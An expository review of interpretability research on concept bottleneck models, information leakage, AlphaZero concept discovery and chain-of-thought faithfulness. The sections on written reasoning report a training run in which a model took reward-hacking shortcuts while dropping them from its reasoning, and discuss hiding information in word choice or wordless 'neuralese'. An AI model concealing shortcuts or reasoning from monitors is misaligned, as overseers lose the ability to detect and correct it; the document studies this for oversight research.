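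Frustration requires two known concepts and a hidden one, so it can't occur with only one known concept. But the example shows why a hidden concept that works against the known ones can do more damage than an unrelated one.

### Does frustration matter in trained models?

Parisini and colleagues then trained models on 600 simulated datasets. Each had 8,000 examples and 50 concepts, and the bottleneck model received labels for 10 to 40 of those concepts. The hidden concepts were unrelated to the known ones, fitted the existing relations among them, or conflicted with those relations.

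| Hidden concepts | Bottleneck accuracy | Unconstrained accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated to the known ones | 78.3% | 93.5% |
| Fit the known ones | 71.8% | 93.6% |
| Conflict with the known ones | 69.9% | 93.6% |

Most of the accuracy loss here came from missing concepts, not frustration. Bottleneck models lost 15 points when the hidden concepts were merely missing, and going from a good fit to a conflict added only about 2 more. That added loss is statistically clear, and the unconstrained models didn't show it, so the conflict didn't make the task itself harder.

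Much of the drop in accuracy from 78.3% to about 70% probably came from the difficulty of learning the known concepts. The theorem doesn't account for this difficulty because it assumes that the model estimates those concepts exactly. When hidden and known concepts are correlated in either direction, the known ones carry some information about the hidden ones, so according to the formula, the best possible bottleneck model should usually benefit in these datasets. The trained models got worse instead, and their average squared error in estimating the known concepts rose from about 2 to 41 when the hidden concepts fitted and 64 when they conflicted.

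The researchers also tried two real tasks, each with and without a frustrating third concept. One was to detect sarcasm in 28,000 news headlines. The known concepts were positive and negative sentiment, which tend to exclude each other. The third concept was the strength of the sentiment, which tends to rise with either one. The other task was to tell gulls from terns in 887 photographs. White upperparts and a gull-like shape tend to occur together, but a solid wing pattern is more common with white upperparts and less common with a gull-like shape.

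| Task | Accuracy with two concepts | Accuracy with three | Frustration with two | Frustration with three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm | 72.8% | 80.5% | 0.045 | 0.005 |
| Gulls and terns | 63.9% | 75.5% | 0.068 | 0.006 |

The fall in frustration was only just significant (p = 0.0488 in both tasks). The two p-values are identical because each test compared ten pairs of results, which allows only a limited set of p-values. The ten results also came from overlapping training data, so the evidence is weaker than the p-values imply. The gains in accuracy were large but not statistically significant (p = 0.058 for sarcasm and 0.097 for the birds).

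A gain would not be surprising even without frustration, since the third concept was useful for the task. To show that frustration matters, the researchers would need to compare this gain with the gain from adding an equally useful concept that doesn't conflict with the others. The score is a promising way to detect an incomplete list, but the researchers have not shown that frustration causes much of the loss on real tasks.

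### Human concepts help when data are scarce

A model trained on little data may do better with human concepts than without them. He and colleagues compare LaBo, a bottleneck model whose concepts come from a language model given the category names, with a plain classifier that uses the same image network but no concepts. The table gives the percentage of correct answers after training on one example per category and on all the data.

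| Images | LaBo, one example | Plain, one example | LaBo, all data | Plain, all data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textures | 53.1 | 43.6 | 76.9 | 82.1 |
| Food | 80.6 | 57.8 | 92.4 | 95.2 |
| Flowers | 82.5 | 47.7 | 99.3 | 99.3 |
| 10 kinds of object | 91.0 | 62.4 | 97.8 | 98.1 |
| 100 kinds of object | 62.7 | 39.3 | 86.0 | 87.3 |
| ImageNet, a large general collection | 51.2 | 42.2 | 84.0 | 84.1 |

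With one training example per category, LaBo is more accurate than the plain classifier in every comparison, by 9 to 35 points. When both use all the data, they tie on flowers, and LaBo is slightly or moderately less accurate on the rest. LaBo's concepts draw on what people have already written about, for example, the petals of a particular flower, which the plain classifier has to learn from photographs. But the choice of concepts matters. Another bottleneck model, V2C-CBM, was slightly less accurate than the plain classifier on textures even with one example per category.

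In *The value of conceptual knowledge*, Davies and Sankar (2026) explain this pattern with a mathematical model of a farmer who wants to know how two fertilizers affect crops. Without a concept of what the fertilizers have in common, the farmer must learn each effect separately. Knowing that both supply nitrogen lets the farmer expect similar effects and use the two together in one trial to measure what they share.

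In a trial, the farmer applies amounts w₁ and w₂ and observes the result

y = θ₁w₁ + θ₂w₂ + u,

where θ₁ and θ₂ are the unknown effects and u is noise. Before any trials, each effect has a variance of σ², and their correlation is ρ. A trial is valuable to the extent that it reduces the average variance, which measures the farmer's uncertainty. The value of the nitrogen concept is the difference between the best reduction a farmer can get by knowing ρ and the best reduction for a farmer who assumes that ρ is zero.

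Suppose σ² is 1, ρ is 0.8 and the noise has a variance of 10. The model then gives these reductions in average variance:

| Trials | With the concept | Without it | Value of the concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 0.58 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| 20 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.04 |
| 1,000 | 0.98 | 0.98 | Less than 0.001 |

The concept's value rises with the number of trials at first, because a farmer who knows what to measure gains more from each additional trial. It then falls, because many trials let a farmer learn both effects well without knowing how they are related. Davies and Sankar prove that this rise and fall occurs in general, and that the value approaches zero as the number of trials grows without limit. They also find that a concept is more valuable when it explains more of the variation, and in this example knowing about nitrogen would have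 no value if ρ were zero.

An experiment in Uganda provided some support, as farmers who received both concepts and data made more profitable decisions than farmers who received only data.

This farmer uses a concept without being limited to it, and will believe the trials if enough of them show that the two fertilizers have different effects. A bottleneck model can't do this because it can't use anything outside its list of concepts. As it gets more data, the benefit of its concepts shrinks towards zero, but an incomplete list still reduces its accuracy. The farmer's concept is also correct, and someone who started from a false one might need many trials to overcome it.

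### Go with and without human games

In Go, where data are almost unlimited, a program that learned without human games beat programs that had learned from them. The version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol in 2016 learned first from games between people and then by playing against itself. In 2017 its developer, DeepMind, introduced AlphaGo Zero, which started with random moves and learned only from its own games. After three days of training, it beat the version that had played Lee by 100 games to 0. After forty days, a larger version of AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Master, a stronger program that had also learned from human games, by 89 to 11.

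The earlier programs differed from AlphaGo Zero in other ways, such as the hand-made features they received as input. DeepMind made a closer comparison by training a network of the same design to predict the moves in human games. As with the farmer's concept, human knowledge was most useful early on. The network trained on human games was the stronger player at first, but AlphaGo Zero overtook it within a day.

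Human games gave the network examples to imitate, but didn't force it to choose moves using concepts that players could name. AlphaGo had studied human games and still played its 37th move against Lee, while probes found many human chess concepts in AlphaZero, which had studied no human games. AlphaGo Zero's victories therefore show that imitating people can limit a program, but not how well AlphaGo Zero would have played using only Go players' concepts. To measure that, someone would have to train it with a bottleneck made of those concepts and let it play just as many games against itself.

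## When does the constraint hide the reasoning that matters?

A Go program built around players' concepts might still choose its moves in some other way. A concept bottleneck model computes its answer only from numbers named after human concepts, but the usual training doesn't stop those numbers from carrying other information too. Written reasoning has a similar weakness, because a model can write easy-to-follow steps while its answer depends on something it never wrote down.

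### How a score for "black wings" can identify the bird

Suppose a model has to tell four equally common birds apart, and its bottleneck contains a single concept, "black wings".

| Bird | Black wings? | Model's score |
|---|---|---|
| Crow | Yes | 0.95 |
| Cormorant | Yes | 0.75 |
| Egret | No | 0.25 |
| Swan | No | 0.05 |

If any score above 0.5 counts as "yes", the model is always right about whether the wings are black. Someone who knew only this would have to guess between two birds and be right half the time. But each bird has its own score, so the model can identify all four.

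The second step of the model needs only multiplication and addition to do this. Let s be the score for a photograph and a the usual score for a species. If the model gives each species 2as − a² points, the species whose usual score is closest to s always gets the most points. A photograph with a score of 0.75 gives the cormorant 0.56 points, the crow 0.52, the egret 0.31 and the swan 0.07.

Training both steps together can encourage this. A common penalty for a wrong or hesitant prediction is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave the right label. The wing scores in the table have an average penalty of 0.17, while a guess between two birds has a penalty of 0.69. The network can therefore lower its total penalty by blurring its wing scores slightly and using the differences to name the bird. Developers can give the concept penalty more weight, but the network can then make the differences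 smaller and multiply them by larger numbers in the second step.

A user can make such a model less accurate by correctly confirming its concepts. When the user sees a cormorant and confirms that its wings are black, the program replaces 0.75 with its standard value for "yes", say 0.95, and the model now answers "crow". If the user does this for every photograph, the model's accuracy falls from 100% to 50%.

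Let C be the true label for a concept, Ĉ the model's number for it and Y the species. Espinosa Zarlenga describes two forms of leakage. Task leakage occurs when the number tells us more about the answer than the true label does:

I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y),

where I(A; B) measures how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. In the example, the true label provides one bit of information about the species and the score provides two. Inter-concept leakage occurs when the number for one concept tells us more about another concept, C′, than the true label does:

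I(Ĉ; C′) > I(C; C′).

Suppose that the crow and the egret have straight beaks and the other two birds don't. Knowing that a bird has black wings then doesn't help you predict whether its beak is straight, but you can tell from its exact score for black wings.

### Testing for leakage

One sign of leakage is a model that does better than its concepts should allow. Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models*, measure it as

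Λ = max(model's accuracy − best accuracy from the true concepts, 0).

The researchers used pictures of ten kinds of clothing and accessories, with eight concepts such as "tops" and "shoes". These concepts sort the ten kinds into only six groups, so that T-shirts, pullovers and shirts, for example, are all tops. Someone who knows only the group can get one kind in each group right, so the best possible accuracy from the concepts alone is 60%. An ordinary bottleneck model scored 91.2%, which makes Λ about 31 points. When they replaced the model's concept scores with the true values, its accuracy fell to 60%, just as the model in the bird example gets worse when a user confirms the wings.

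This test works only if the true concepts don't fully identify the answer. On the standard collection of bird photographs, the limit is 100%, because all photographs of a species share a list of labels that no other species has. A bottleneck model that scores 74% there gets a Λ of zero however much it leaks. Saralajew and colleagues found that the limit would be far lower with labels for individual photographs. So a Λ of zero may depend more on how people made the labels than on the model.

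Researchers can also shuffle the concept labels before training, giving each photograph the labels of another one picked at random. The labels then contain no information about which bird is in the photograph. If the model still names the birds well, the concept numbers must contain information about the birds that isn't about the concepts. Tapli and colleagues used the same logic when they replaced the concepts with random strings of letters.

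A good score after shuffling is a reason to distrust the design, but it doesn't measure how much a particular model leaks. A model trained on real labels may leak less. Nobody can predict a shuffled label from a photograph, so the concept penalty gives the network little useful guidance, and the concept values are freer than usual to carry other information.

### Would yes-or-no concepts solve it?

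In the bird example, the leak would disappear if the model passed on only "yes" or "no". *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (Park, 2026) lists this among the usual remedies, along with training the two steps separately, but notes that models with yes-or-no concepts are often less accurate. In Park's comparison, the loss was small. On the bird photographs, a model with graded scores was right 67.5% of the time and one with yes-or-no concepts 67.3%. On 100 kinds of object, the figures were 39.3% and 38.0%.

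Yes-or-no answers limit information leakage but don't prevent it. Eight of them have 256 possible combinations, enough to give each of 200 bird species its own code. A network with over a hundred concepts could get a few of them wrong in a pattern that identifies the species and still score high on average concept accuracy. Separate training removes any reward for this, because the part of the network that estimates the concepts gets no feedback on the final answer.

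Park's model recovers some accuracy by learning which features tend to occur together. A bird with a black crown usually has a black throat, so evidence for one is evidence for the other. The model scored 72.4% on the birds, better than either simpler version, and Park reports that it does not leak. But its final answer is an average over many yes-or-no lists and depends on how probable each list is, so some graded information can get back in. This makes the tests for leakage more important than the yes-or-no format.

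Kalampalikis and colleagues limit which concepts can affect which answers. In their clothing model, only the concept "tops" can count for or against "T-shirt". The model scored about 90% without these limits and with the concepts treated as independent. With the limits, it scored about 57%, below the 60% that the true concepts allow. The score for "tops" could still distinguish the garments, for example by being 0.9 for T-shirts and 0.6 for shirts, but there was no sign of this in the trained models.

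### Was there ever a bottleneck?

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) argue in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* that leakage follows from what developers train these models to do. Training requires that people be able to work out each concept from its number, but it doesn't prevent the number from containing other information. Even a number that encoded the whole photograph would fully meet the requirement.

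Their clearest evidence comes from pictures of simple objects. The models had to name an object's shape using concepts for its other properties, such as colour and size, which give little information about shape. The ordinary bottleneck model got every concept right and also named the shape correctly 99.9% of the time. Models that passed on only a yes or no for each concept scored about 24%. A model can therefore get every concept right and still give an answer that depends very little on those concepts.

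The numbers also retained information the task didn't need. Almudévar and colleagues measured how much the numbers reduced uncertainty about facts outside the list of concepts for someone who already knew the true concepts. The numbers reduced uncertainty about the object's vertical position, which had no bearing on its shape, by 7.4%, compared with 11.3% for an unconstrained network. On the bird photographs, the ordinary bottleneck removed nothing by this measure, since both kinds of model reduced uncertainty by 3.8% about the left-out features that helped to identify the species.

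The remedy they propose is a minimal concept bottleneck model, which adds a penalty for surplus information. If Z is the number for a concept, C its true label and X the picture, training pushes

I(Z; X | C)

towards zero. Once someone knows the true label, the number should then reveal nothing more about the picture. In practice, the program pulls the number towards +3 whenever the concept is present and −3 whenever it is absent, and adds random noise that drowns small differences. The crow and the cormorant would both end up near +3, and the model would have to guess between them.

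The table gives the percentage of correct answers with the heaviest penalty they tried.

| Task | Unconstrained | Ordinary bottleneck | Minimal bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape of an object | 100.0 | 99.9 | 24.9 |
| Shape of an object in a drawn room | 100.0 | 100.0 | 30.1 |
| 10 kinds of object | 72.1 | 73.8 | 70.5 |
| 200 bird species | 77.4 | 77.6 | 73.5 |
| 50 kinds of animal | 91.6 | 91.1 | 88.7 |

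For the two shape tasks, nearly all of the ordinary model's accuracy came from leakage. The drops in the other rows are smaller, but the penalty was also less effective there. On the birds, it reduced the surplus information from 3.8% to 2.4%, with margins of error of about one point, so the minimal model was still leaking. Almudévar and colleagues acknowledge that leakage is difficult to remove completely when the pictures vary a lot.

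They also argue that the minimal model's lower accuracy shouldn't count against it, because both models recognise the concepts about equally well and the minimal one relies less on information other than the concepts. This is reasonable if the purpose is to find out what the concepts can support. A hospital choosing between the two models would still want to know how many more patients the minimal one gets wrong.

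### The case for benign leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga considers the problem from the hospital's side. Most lists of concepts leave out something relevant, so a model without leakage will usually be less accurate than it could be, and people may not use it. Espinosa Zarlenga therefore proposes that developers control leakage instead of trying to eliminate it, and calls acceptable leakage benign.

Benign leakage requires each concept's representation to have two parts, one that holds the concept and a remainder, R. Two conditions apply:

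- Sufficiency: I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C). The remainders together supply whatever the picture reveals about the answer beyond the concepts.
- Localization: the part that holds a concept tells us as much about the answer, given everything else in the bottleneck, as the true label would, given the other true labels.

A benign version of the four-bird model would have one number for black wings, which is the same for the crow and the cormorant, and a second that tells apart birds with the same wings. A user who confirms that the wings are black changes only the first number, and the model still answers "cormorant".

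To encourage this separation, developers can add a training step that replaces all the model's concept values with the true ones, lets the model answer, and penalises its mistakes. The true values can't carry anything extra, so the network has to keep the extra information where corrections don't overwrite it. Espinosa Zarlenga proves that, under certain assumptions, minimising this penalty is equivalent to meeting the sufficiency condition. There is no such proof for localization, but the argument is that networks tend to learn simple solutions, and using a concept where it already is should be simpler than storing it again elsewhere.

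The main comparison used only 22 of the bird concepts. The leaky model had those 22 and a side channel of 500 numbers with no assigned meaning.

| Measure | Strict model | Leaky model |
|---|---|---|
| Species named correctly | 47.6% | 73.3% |
| Score for recognising concepts | 93.9 | 93.7 |
| Response to corrections | Improves | Improves more |

The concept score is the percentage chance that the model gives a higher value to a photograph with the feature than to one without it. On these measures, the leaky model scores almost as well and identifies far more birds. Espinosa Zarlenga concludes that it isn't clear in what sense the leaky model is less interpretable, and rejects the common claim that leakage always spoils corrections.

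The experiment refutes that claim. Some other leaky models stopped responding to corrections when their concept list was short, but the additional training made them respond again. The damage in the cormorant example comes from storing two kinds of information in one number, and a model that stores them separately can avoid it.

### Do these measures show the reasoning?

The 25.7-point difference in accuracy between the leaky and strict models is the best evidence of how much someone reading the 22 concepts misses. The leaky model is right and the strict one wrong on at least a quarter of the photographs. The two recognise the concepts about equally well, so most of the improvement must come from the side channel.

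The score for recognising concepts only compares the concept values with the labels, so it would stay the same even if the side channel decided every answer. Almudévar and colleagues' shape model recognised the concepts perfectly, but its answers barely depended on them.

Response to correction is more informative, because a model that ignored its concepts wouldn't respond at all. But an otherwise opaque network can also pass this test. In another of Espinosa Zarlenga's results, a network trained with no bottleneck and no penalty for wrong concepts became more accurate when people corrected 22 of its internal numbers, as long as its training had included such corrections. Espinosa Zarlenga rightly presents this as a success for the training method. However, a correction only shows that a concept can change the answer, not what produced the answer before anyone intervened.

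Both models end by adding up weighted numbers, and Espinosa Zarlenga also compared which five had the largest weights for each species. On average, the leaky and strict models shared 4.31 of the five. Two strict models trained from different random starting points shared 4.45, and a leaky model without the additional training shared only 2.01 with the strict one.

This is good evidence that the leaky model gives its concepts similar importance relative to each other, but weaker evidence about the side channel, which could have a large effect through many small weights. For example, if five concepts each have a weight of 2 and a value of 1, they contribute 10 points in total. If the 500 unnamed numbers each have a weight of 0.1 and a value of 1, they contribute 50 points, but none appears in the top five.

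A measure that Kalampalikis and colleagues introduce comes closer to the question. They divide the model's predictive power between the concepts and the side channel:

CCI = φ_c / (φ_c + φ_s),

where φ_c and φ_s are the contributions of the concepts and the side channel. Each contribution is the average of what a channel adds when it is the only one and what it adds to the other. The published measure uses prediction errors, but accuracy is enough to show how it works. Suppose that guessing gives about 0%, the concepts alone 48% and both channels together 73%. If the side channel alone would give 70%, the concepts contribute (48 + 3)/2 = 25.5 points and the side channel (70 + 25)/2 = 47.5, so CCI is 0.35. If the side channel alone would give only 30%, CCI is 0.62. Two models with the same accuracy, and the same accuracy from concepts alone, can therefore depend on their concepts to very different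 extents.

Kalampalikis and colleagues recommend keeping CCI above 0.5. Developers can raise it by switching the side channel off at random during training, which forces the model to use the concepts as much as it can. In their experiments, models with a higher CCI also improved more when people corrected them. With its side channel, their clothing model scored 92.4%, about the same as an unconstrained network.

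Another advantage of a declared side channel over leakage inside the concept numbers is that users can see when it matters. In the clothing model, the side channel varied a good deal for T-shirts and shirts, which the concepts can't tell apart, but hardly at all for trousers and dresses, which the concepts already identify. A developer could run such a model with and without the side channel and warn the user whenever the two answers differ. Almudévar and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for future work, with a separate variable for useful information that fits none of the concepts.

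A strict model's concepts explain its prediction even when the list of concepts is incomplete, because the model uses nothing else to predict. If it calls a cormorant a crow, its concepts explain why it said "crow", though they may not explain why the bird is a cormorant. A leaky model's concepts give only part of the reason for its answer, even when the answer is right. Espinosa Zarlenga concedes that people can't fully reconstruct a leaky model's reasoning from its concepts, but confuses explaining a prediction with explaining the correct answer when replying that a strict model with an incomplete list can't fully explain its predictions either.

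The definition of "benign" is also weaker than the word suggests, because neither condition restricts what the remainder contains. The remainder might distinguish birds by the curve of the neck or by whether there is water in the background. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that shortcuts like the water background are a legitimate concern but treats them as a general problem of neural networks. But catching shortcuts is why many people want named concepts in the first place. Doctors could spot the mistake about asthma and pneumonia only because "asthma" was one of the terms in the model.

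### When written reasoning is a bottleneck

Written reasoning can also be a bottleneck, but only if the model needs it to reach the answer. A language model runs through its layers once for each word, or part of a word, that it writes. Suppose it has 60 layers and each can carry out one step of a calculation. Inside the network, information moves only from lower layers to higher ones, and this includes information from the processing of earlier words. Only the text returns from the top of the network to the bottom.

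A calculation of 200 steps, each of which depends on the one before, must then pass through the text at least three times, while a calculation of 20 steps needn't pass through it at all. Anything the model writes about the shorter calculation is only a report, and the model could reach the same answer even if the report were inaccurate. Real layers don't divide their work so neatly, and one layer can do many things in parallel, but the number of consecutive steps the model can take without writing is still limited.

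A Google DeepMind paper described by METR (2025), an organisation that tests AI models, fits this account. Contrary to earlier results, it found that written reasoning is more faithful when a model needs it to complete the task. A single figure for how faithful a model's reasoning is would therefore mislead, since the same model may reason openly on a hard problem and give an unreliable report on an easy one. The line between hard and easy also moves as models improve, because they can do more before they have to write anything.

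The reasoning that people most want to see may be easy enough for a model to do without writing it down. A long programming task can require pages of written work, but deciding to satisfy the tests without solving the problem might take only a few steps, which could happen between one word and the next. A reader would then see a faithful record of the work that leaves out this decision.

Even when the calculation has to pass through the text, it doesn't have to depend on what the text means to a reader. A model could in principle use the choice between "so" and "therefore" to store a result, much as the difference between 0.95 and 0.75 distinguishes a crow from a cormorant. To check for this, researchers can paraphrase the reasoning and see whether the model still reaches the same answer. They can also change a step and see whether the answer changes. Like correcting a concept, this can show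 that the model was using the step, but it can't rule out that the model was using other things as well.

### A penalty on Gemini's reasoning

Developers can accidentally make a model's written reasoning less informative. Language models sometimes earn a high score in training by taking a shortcut that satisfies the grader without doing the task. Researchers call this reward hacking. If developers penalise shortcuts and the penalty also applies to the written reasoning, the model can reduce the penalty by leaving the shortcuts out of its reasoning while still taking them.

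Google found this in a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts had reached the model's reasoning unintentionally. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) analyses the run, which was small and not part of any model that Google released. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the main results:

- Words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning over the course of training.
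- Signs of reward hacking in the solutions became 26% more frequent.
- The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Someone who monitored only the reasoning would have concluded that the model was improving, when it was getting worse. If the 26% applies to the number of shortcuts, which is a rough assumption, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there would be 126 at the end. Unmentioned shortcuts would rise from about 11 to 46, while mentioned ones would fall only from about 89 to 80. The model's use of shortcut-related words therefore declined much faster than its disclosure of shortcuts, so a monitor that counted suspicious words would have been especially misleading. A monitor that read the reasoning more carefully might still have caught most of the shortcuts, since the model mentioned 63.6% of them even at the end.

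The report also compares this run with a similar one done after the developers stopped showing graders the reasoning. In that run the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. This is reasonable evidence that the penalty, rather than training itself, caused the silence. But it comes from one small run and one comparison, so the exact percentages may not hold for larger models. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) cites the episode as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

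A model can respond to such pressure only to the extent that it can control what it writes while it works. Cheng reports that an earlier Google model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, shows more of this control than any current model on a test called CoTControl. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because the test did not yet exist. Clean-looking reasoning is less reassuring when a model is able to leave things out, though that ability is not evidence that it does so.

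### Reasoning without text

Developers could also remove the text. After each step, an ordinary language model picks one word or part of a word and starts the next step from it. A model can instead take the internal activity from the top of the network, a list of several thousand numbers, and feed it back in at the bottom. Researchers have built experimental models that work this way. Hashim's term for this kind of reasoning is "neuralese". It can continue for as many steps as written reasoning without producing a sentence.

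Reasoning in lists of numbers instead of words is attractive because the lists can carry much more information. A choice from a vocabulary of 100,000 items conveys at most about 17 bits, while a list of 4,096 numbers with 16 bits each can hold up to 65,536 bits. A model that must put an intermediate result into words has to discard most of what it has worked out, and may have to work some of it out again later. Writing a single word also forces it to settle on one option, while a list of numbers could keep several open.

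The same limit makes written reasoning useful to people. Without it, a long calculation no longer has to appear in readable form, and the argument about 200 steps and 60 layers no longer applies. Researchers could still train probes on the numbers, but a probe finds only the concepts its designers thought to look for. The developer could also ask the model to explain itself afterwards, but that explanation would be only a report of the calculation, and training the model to satisfy human graders might produce a human simulator, which reports what people would believe.

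### Concealment and thoughts without words

A model can leave reasoning out of its written output because training discouraged it from writing that reasoning down, or because no words exist for it. The Google run is an example of the first cause. Early in training, the model described what it was doing in ordinary words that people could understand, and it did so less as the penalty took effect.

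AlphaGo's 37th move may be an example of reasoning that human concepts can't express. Nobody had penalised the program for explaining itself, and even a completely honest version that could talk might have had no words for the move's purpose.

Leakage in the bird models often occurs simply because the list of concepts is incomplete. When Espinosa Zarlenga gave a model 22 concepts, people already had names for another 90 features in the same photographs. The side channel probably carried some information about those features, which a longer list would have made visible. Any information that still leaked with the longer list would be a better candidate for knowledge that people have no words for.

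Comparing different versions of a model can help tell these causes apart. If an earlier version, or one trained without the penalty, mentions something that the present version leaves out, words for it exist and training has probably suppressed them. If nothing that any version writes explains the model's success, the missing reasoning may have no ready translation. This second sign is much weaker, because a model may also leave out something familiar that it never needed to write down.

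A model that conceals its reasoning needs a different remedy from one that can't put its reasoning into words. Developers can reduce concealment by keeping penalties away from the reasoning, as Google says it does. That won't help a model that lacks the words, and it may not prevent concealment if graders still judge the explanations that the model gives to users. Suppose a model identifies a disease from a pattern in a scan that medicine has no term for. It could say that it relied on something it can't describe, or it could point to a slightly enlarged vessel that had little to do with its answer. Graders who reward explanations they can follow will prefer the one about the vessel, so training would teach the model to conceal its use of a pattern that it couldn't have explained anyway.

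## Can people learn the machine's concepts instead?

When a model recognises a disease from a pattern that medicine has no term for, doctors could try to learn and name the pattern instead of requiring an explanation in existing medical terms. The most developed attempt at something like this comes from chess, where computers have long outplayed people and a good move is easier to check than a good diagnosis.

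### What only the machine knows

*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) treats human knowledge (H) and machine knowledge (M) as overlapping sets. Probes for human concepts, like those that McGrath and colleagues used on AlphaZero, can find only knowledge in the overlap. Schut and colleagues searched M − H, the part of the machine's knowledge that people lack. This part includes concepts nobody has thought of and familiar concepts combined in ways nobody has tried. AlphaZero's strength also comes from how much it calculates, but the researchers set that aside because people can't learn it from the machine.

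### Finding a concept without knowing what it is

AlphaZero's network suggests moves and estimates who is winning. A search program follows the suggestions several moves deep and chooses a line of play. Schut and colleagues assume that a concept behind this choice appears in the network's activity as a weighted sum. If z is the list of 16,384 numbers in one late layer and v is the list of weights for the concept, then v·z measures how strongly the concept is present.

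To find v, they compare the preferred line with an inferior one that the search considered and rejected. Let z⁺ₜ be the activity after t moves of the preferred line, and z⁻ₜ the activity after t moves of the inferior one. They look for the v with the smallest total of absolute weights, ‖v‖₁, such that

v·z⁺ₜ ≥ v·z⁻ₜ for every t.

Keeping the total small pushes most of the weights to zero, which fits the paper's definition of a concept as a unit of knowledge with nothing irrelevant in it. In practice, the inequality needs a margin, because otherwise an all-zero v would satisfy it. The problem is convex, so a program can find the best solution without getting stuck on one that is only better than nearby ones.

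Suppose the activity consisted of only three numbers. After one move, the preferred line exceeds the inferior one by (2, 0, 1), and after the next by (2, 1, −1). With a margin of 1, the best v is (0.5, 0, 0). It gives zero weight to the second and third numbers because neither is higher in the preferred line after both moves.

Nobody has to label any positions for this. When a plan works by preventing something, such as the loss of a piece, the inequality is reversed. To favour advanced ideas, the researchers used only positions where a stronger and a weaker version of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move.

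*Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, the 2023 version of the study, also describes a test on strategic themes that players already knew. When the researchers pushed the network's activity in the direction of a theme, AlphaZero solved more puzzles on that theme. This suggests that the network uses such directions, though the test did not cover the new concepts.

### Which concepts survived

Many of the vectors describe known ideas or fit only one position, so Schut and colleagues filtered them twice. They first tested whether another network could learn the concept. For each vector, they collected other positions, called prototypes, that satisfy the same inequalities. They chose as the student an earlier version of AlphaZero that picked the same best move as the final version in fewer than 20% of the prototypes. They trained it on some of the prototypes and tested it on the rest.

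Students trained on a concept's prototypes improved much more than students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. After 50 passes through a small set of prototypes, they did as well on that concept as AlphaZero had after 10,000 to 250,000 steps of ordinary training. The filter removed 97.6% of the vectors.

The other filter was for novelty. The researchers ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and as many from human games through the network, and extracted a set of basic patterns from each group. They kept a vector only if AlphaZero's patterns reproduced it more accurately than an equal number of human patterns, whatever that number was. This removed another 27.1%. Of every 1,000 vectors, about 17 would pass both filters.

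AlphaZero's games produced more variety inside the network than human games did. The late layer had 8,269 independent patterns from AlphaZero's games, about 5% more than the 7,857 from human games, although the positions themselves were about equally varied. But the novelty filter is weaker evidence that a particular concept is new to people. The vectors came from AlphaZero's games, so patterns from those games may reproduce them better even if the concept isn't new. An idea can also be missing from grandmasters' games because grandmasters know it and think it is bad.

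### Teaching four grandmasters

The researchers then tried to teach the surviving concepts to Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, each of whom has held a world championship title. Each player solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, then saw the same puzzles with the lines AlphaZero chose, and finally solved new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them which puzzles shared a concept or what the concepts were.

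Each player saw 36 to 48 puzzles, counting repeats. The scores come from 12 to 16 puzzles before the lesson and about as many after it.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after | Reported gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 16 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | 6 |

The last row contains a small error, since going from 6 of 16 to 7 of 15 is a gain of 9 percentage points. The 2023 version gives the later score as 44%, which would fit 7 of 16. Together, the players went from solving a quarter of the puzzles to nearly half.

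One concept that a grandmaster seems to have learned is to make a quiet move that improves a piece and creates a weakness to exploit later. In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop directly to a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero first moves the bishop further forward, where Black may want to chase it away with a pawn, then retreats it to the square the grandmaster chose. The pawn's advance weakens the area around Black's king. In one line of play, this lets White give up the queen for a bishop and a knight and still come out ahead, a sacrifice that would lose if the pawn had not advanced.

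The grandmaster missed AlphaZero's move in all four puzzles on this concept before the lesson and found it in two of four afterwards. In one of these two, the right move was to tie a rook to the defence of a pawn before starting play on the other side of the board.

Another concept involved gaining space while a pawn down. A grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle before the lesson but missed it in a new puzzle afterwards. The grandmaster rejected the right pawn advance because Black could reply with a rook move that kept the extra pawn. AlphaZero rates the rook as badly placed there and keeps advancing. The researchers think that people prioritize material and king safety, and that this concept may need more examples.

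### How much the chess study shows

Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept. They report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which would put the gain seven standard errors above zero. But scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2. Changes that uneven imply a standard error of at least 0.32, which puts the gain at most 2.7 standard errors above zero. Some improvement is still likely, but the evidence for it is much weaker than the published standard error suggests.

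The study also had no control group. The players may have learned only that the answer would be strange, and started to look for moves they would normally dismiss. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this but think it is less likely with top players, who look for unobvious ideas all the time. A second group could have studied random AlphaZero moves before taking the same final test. The researchers made this comparison for the student networks, and networks that learned one concept also got better at unrelated positions, so general improvement does happen. At least one player, Kramnik, also had a head start because he had helped write the earlier study that probed AlphaZero for human concepts.

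An answer counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's. This scoring could understate what the players learned, because they often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments and then chose another. It could also overstate what they learned, because someone can learn to predict which moves a program will choose without understanding why those moves work.

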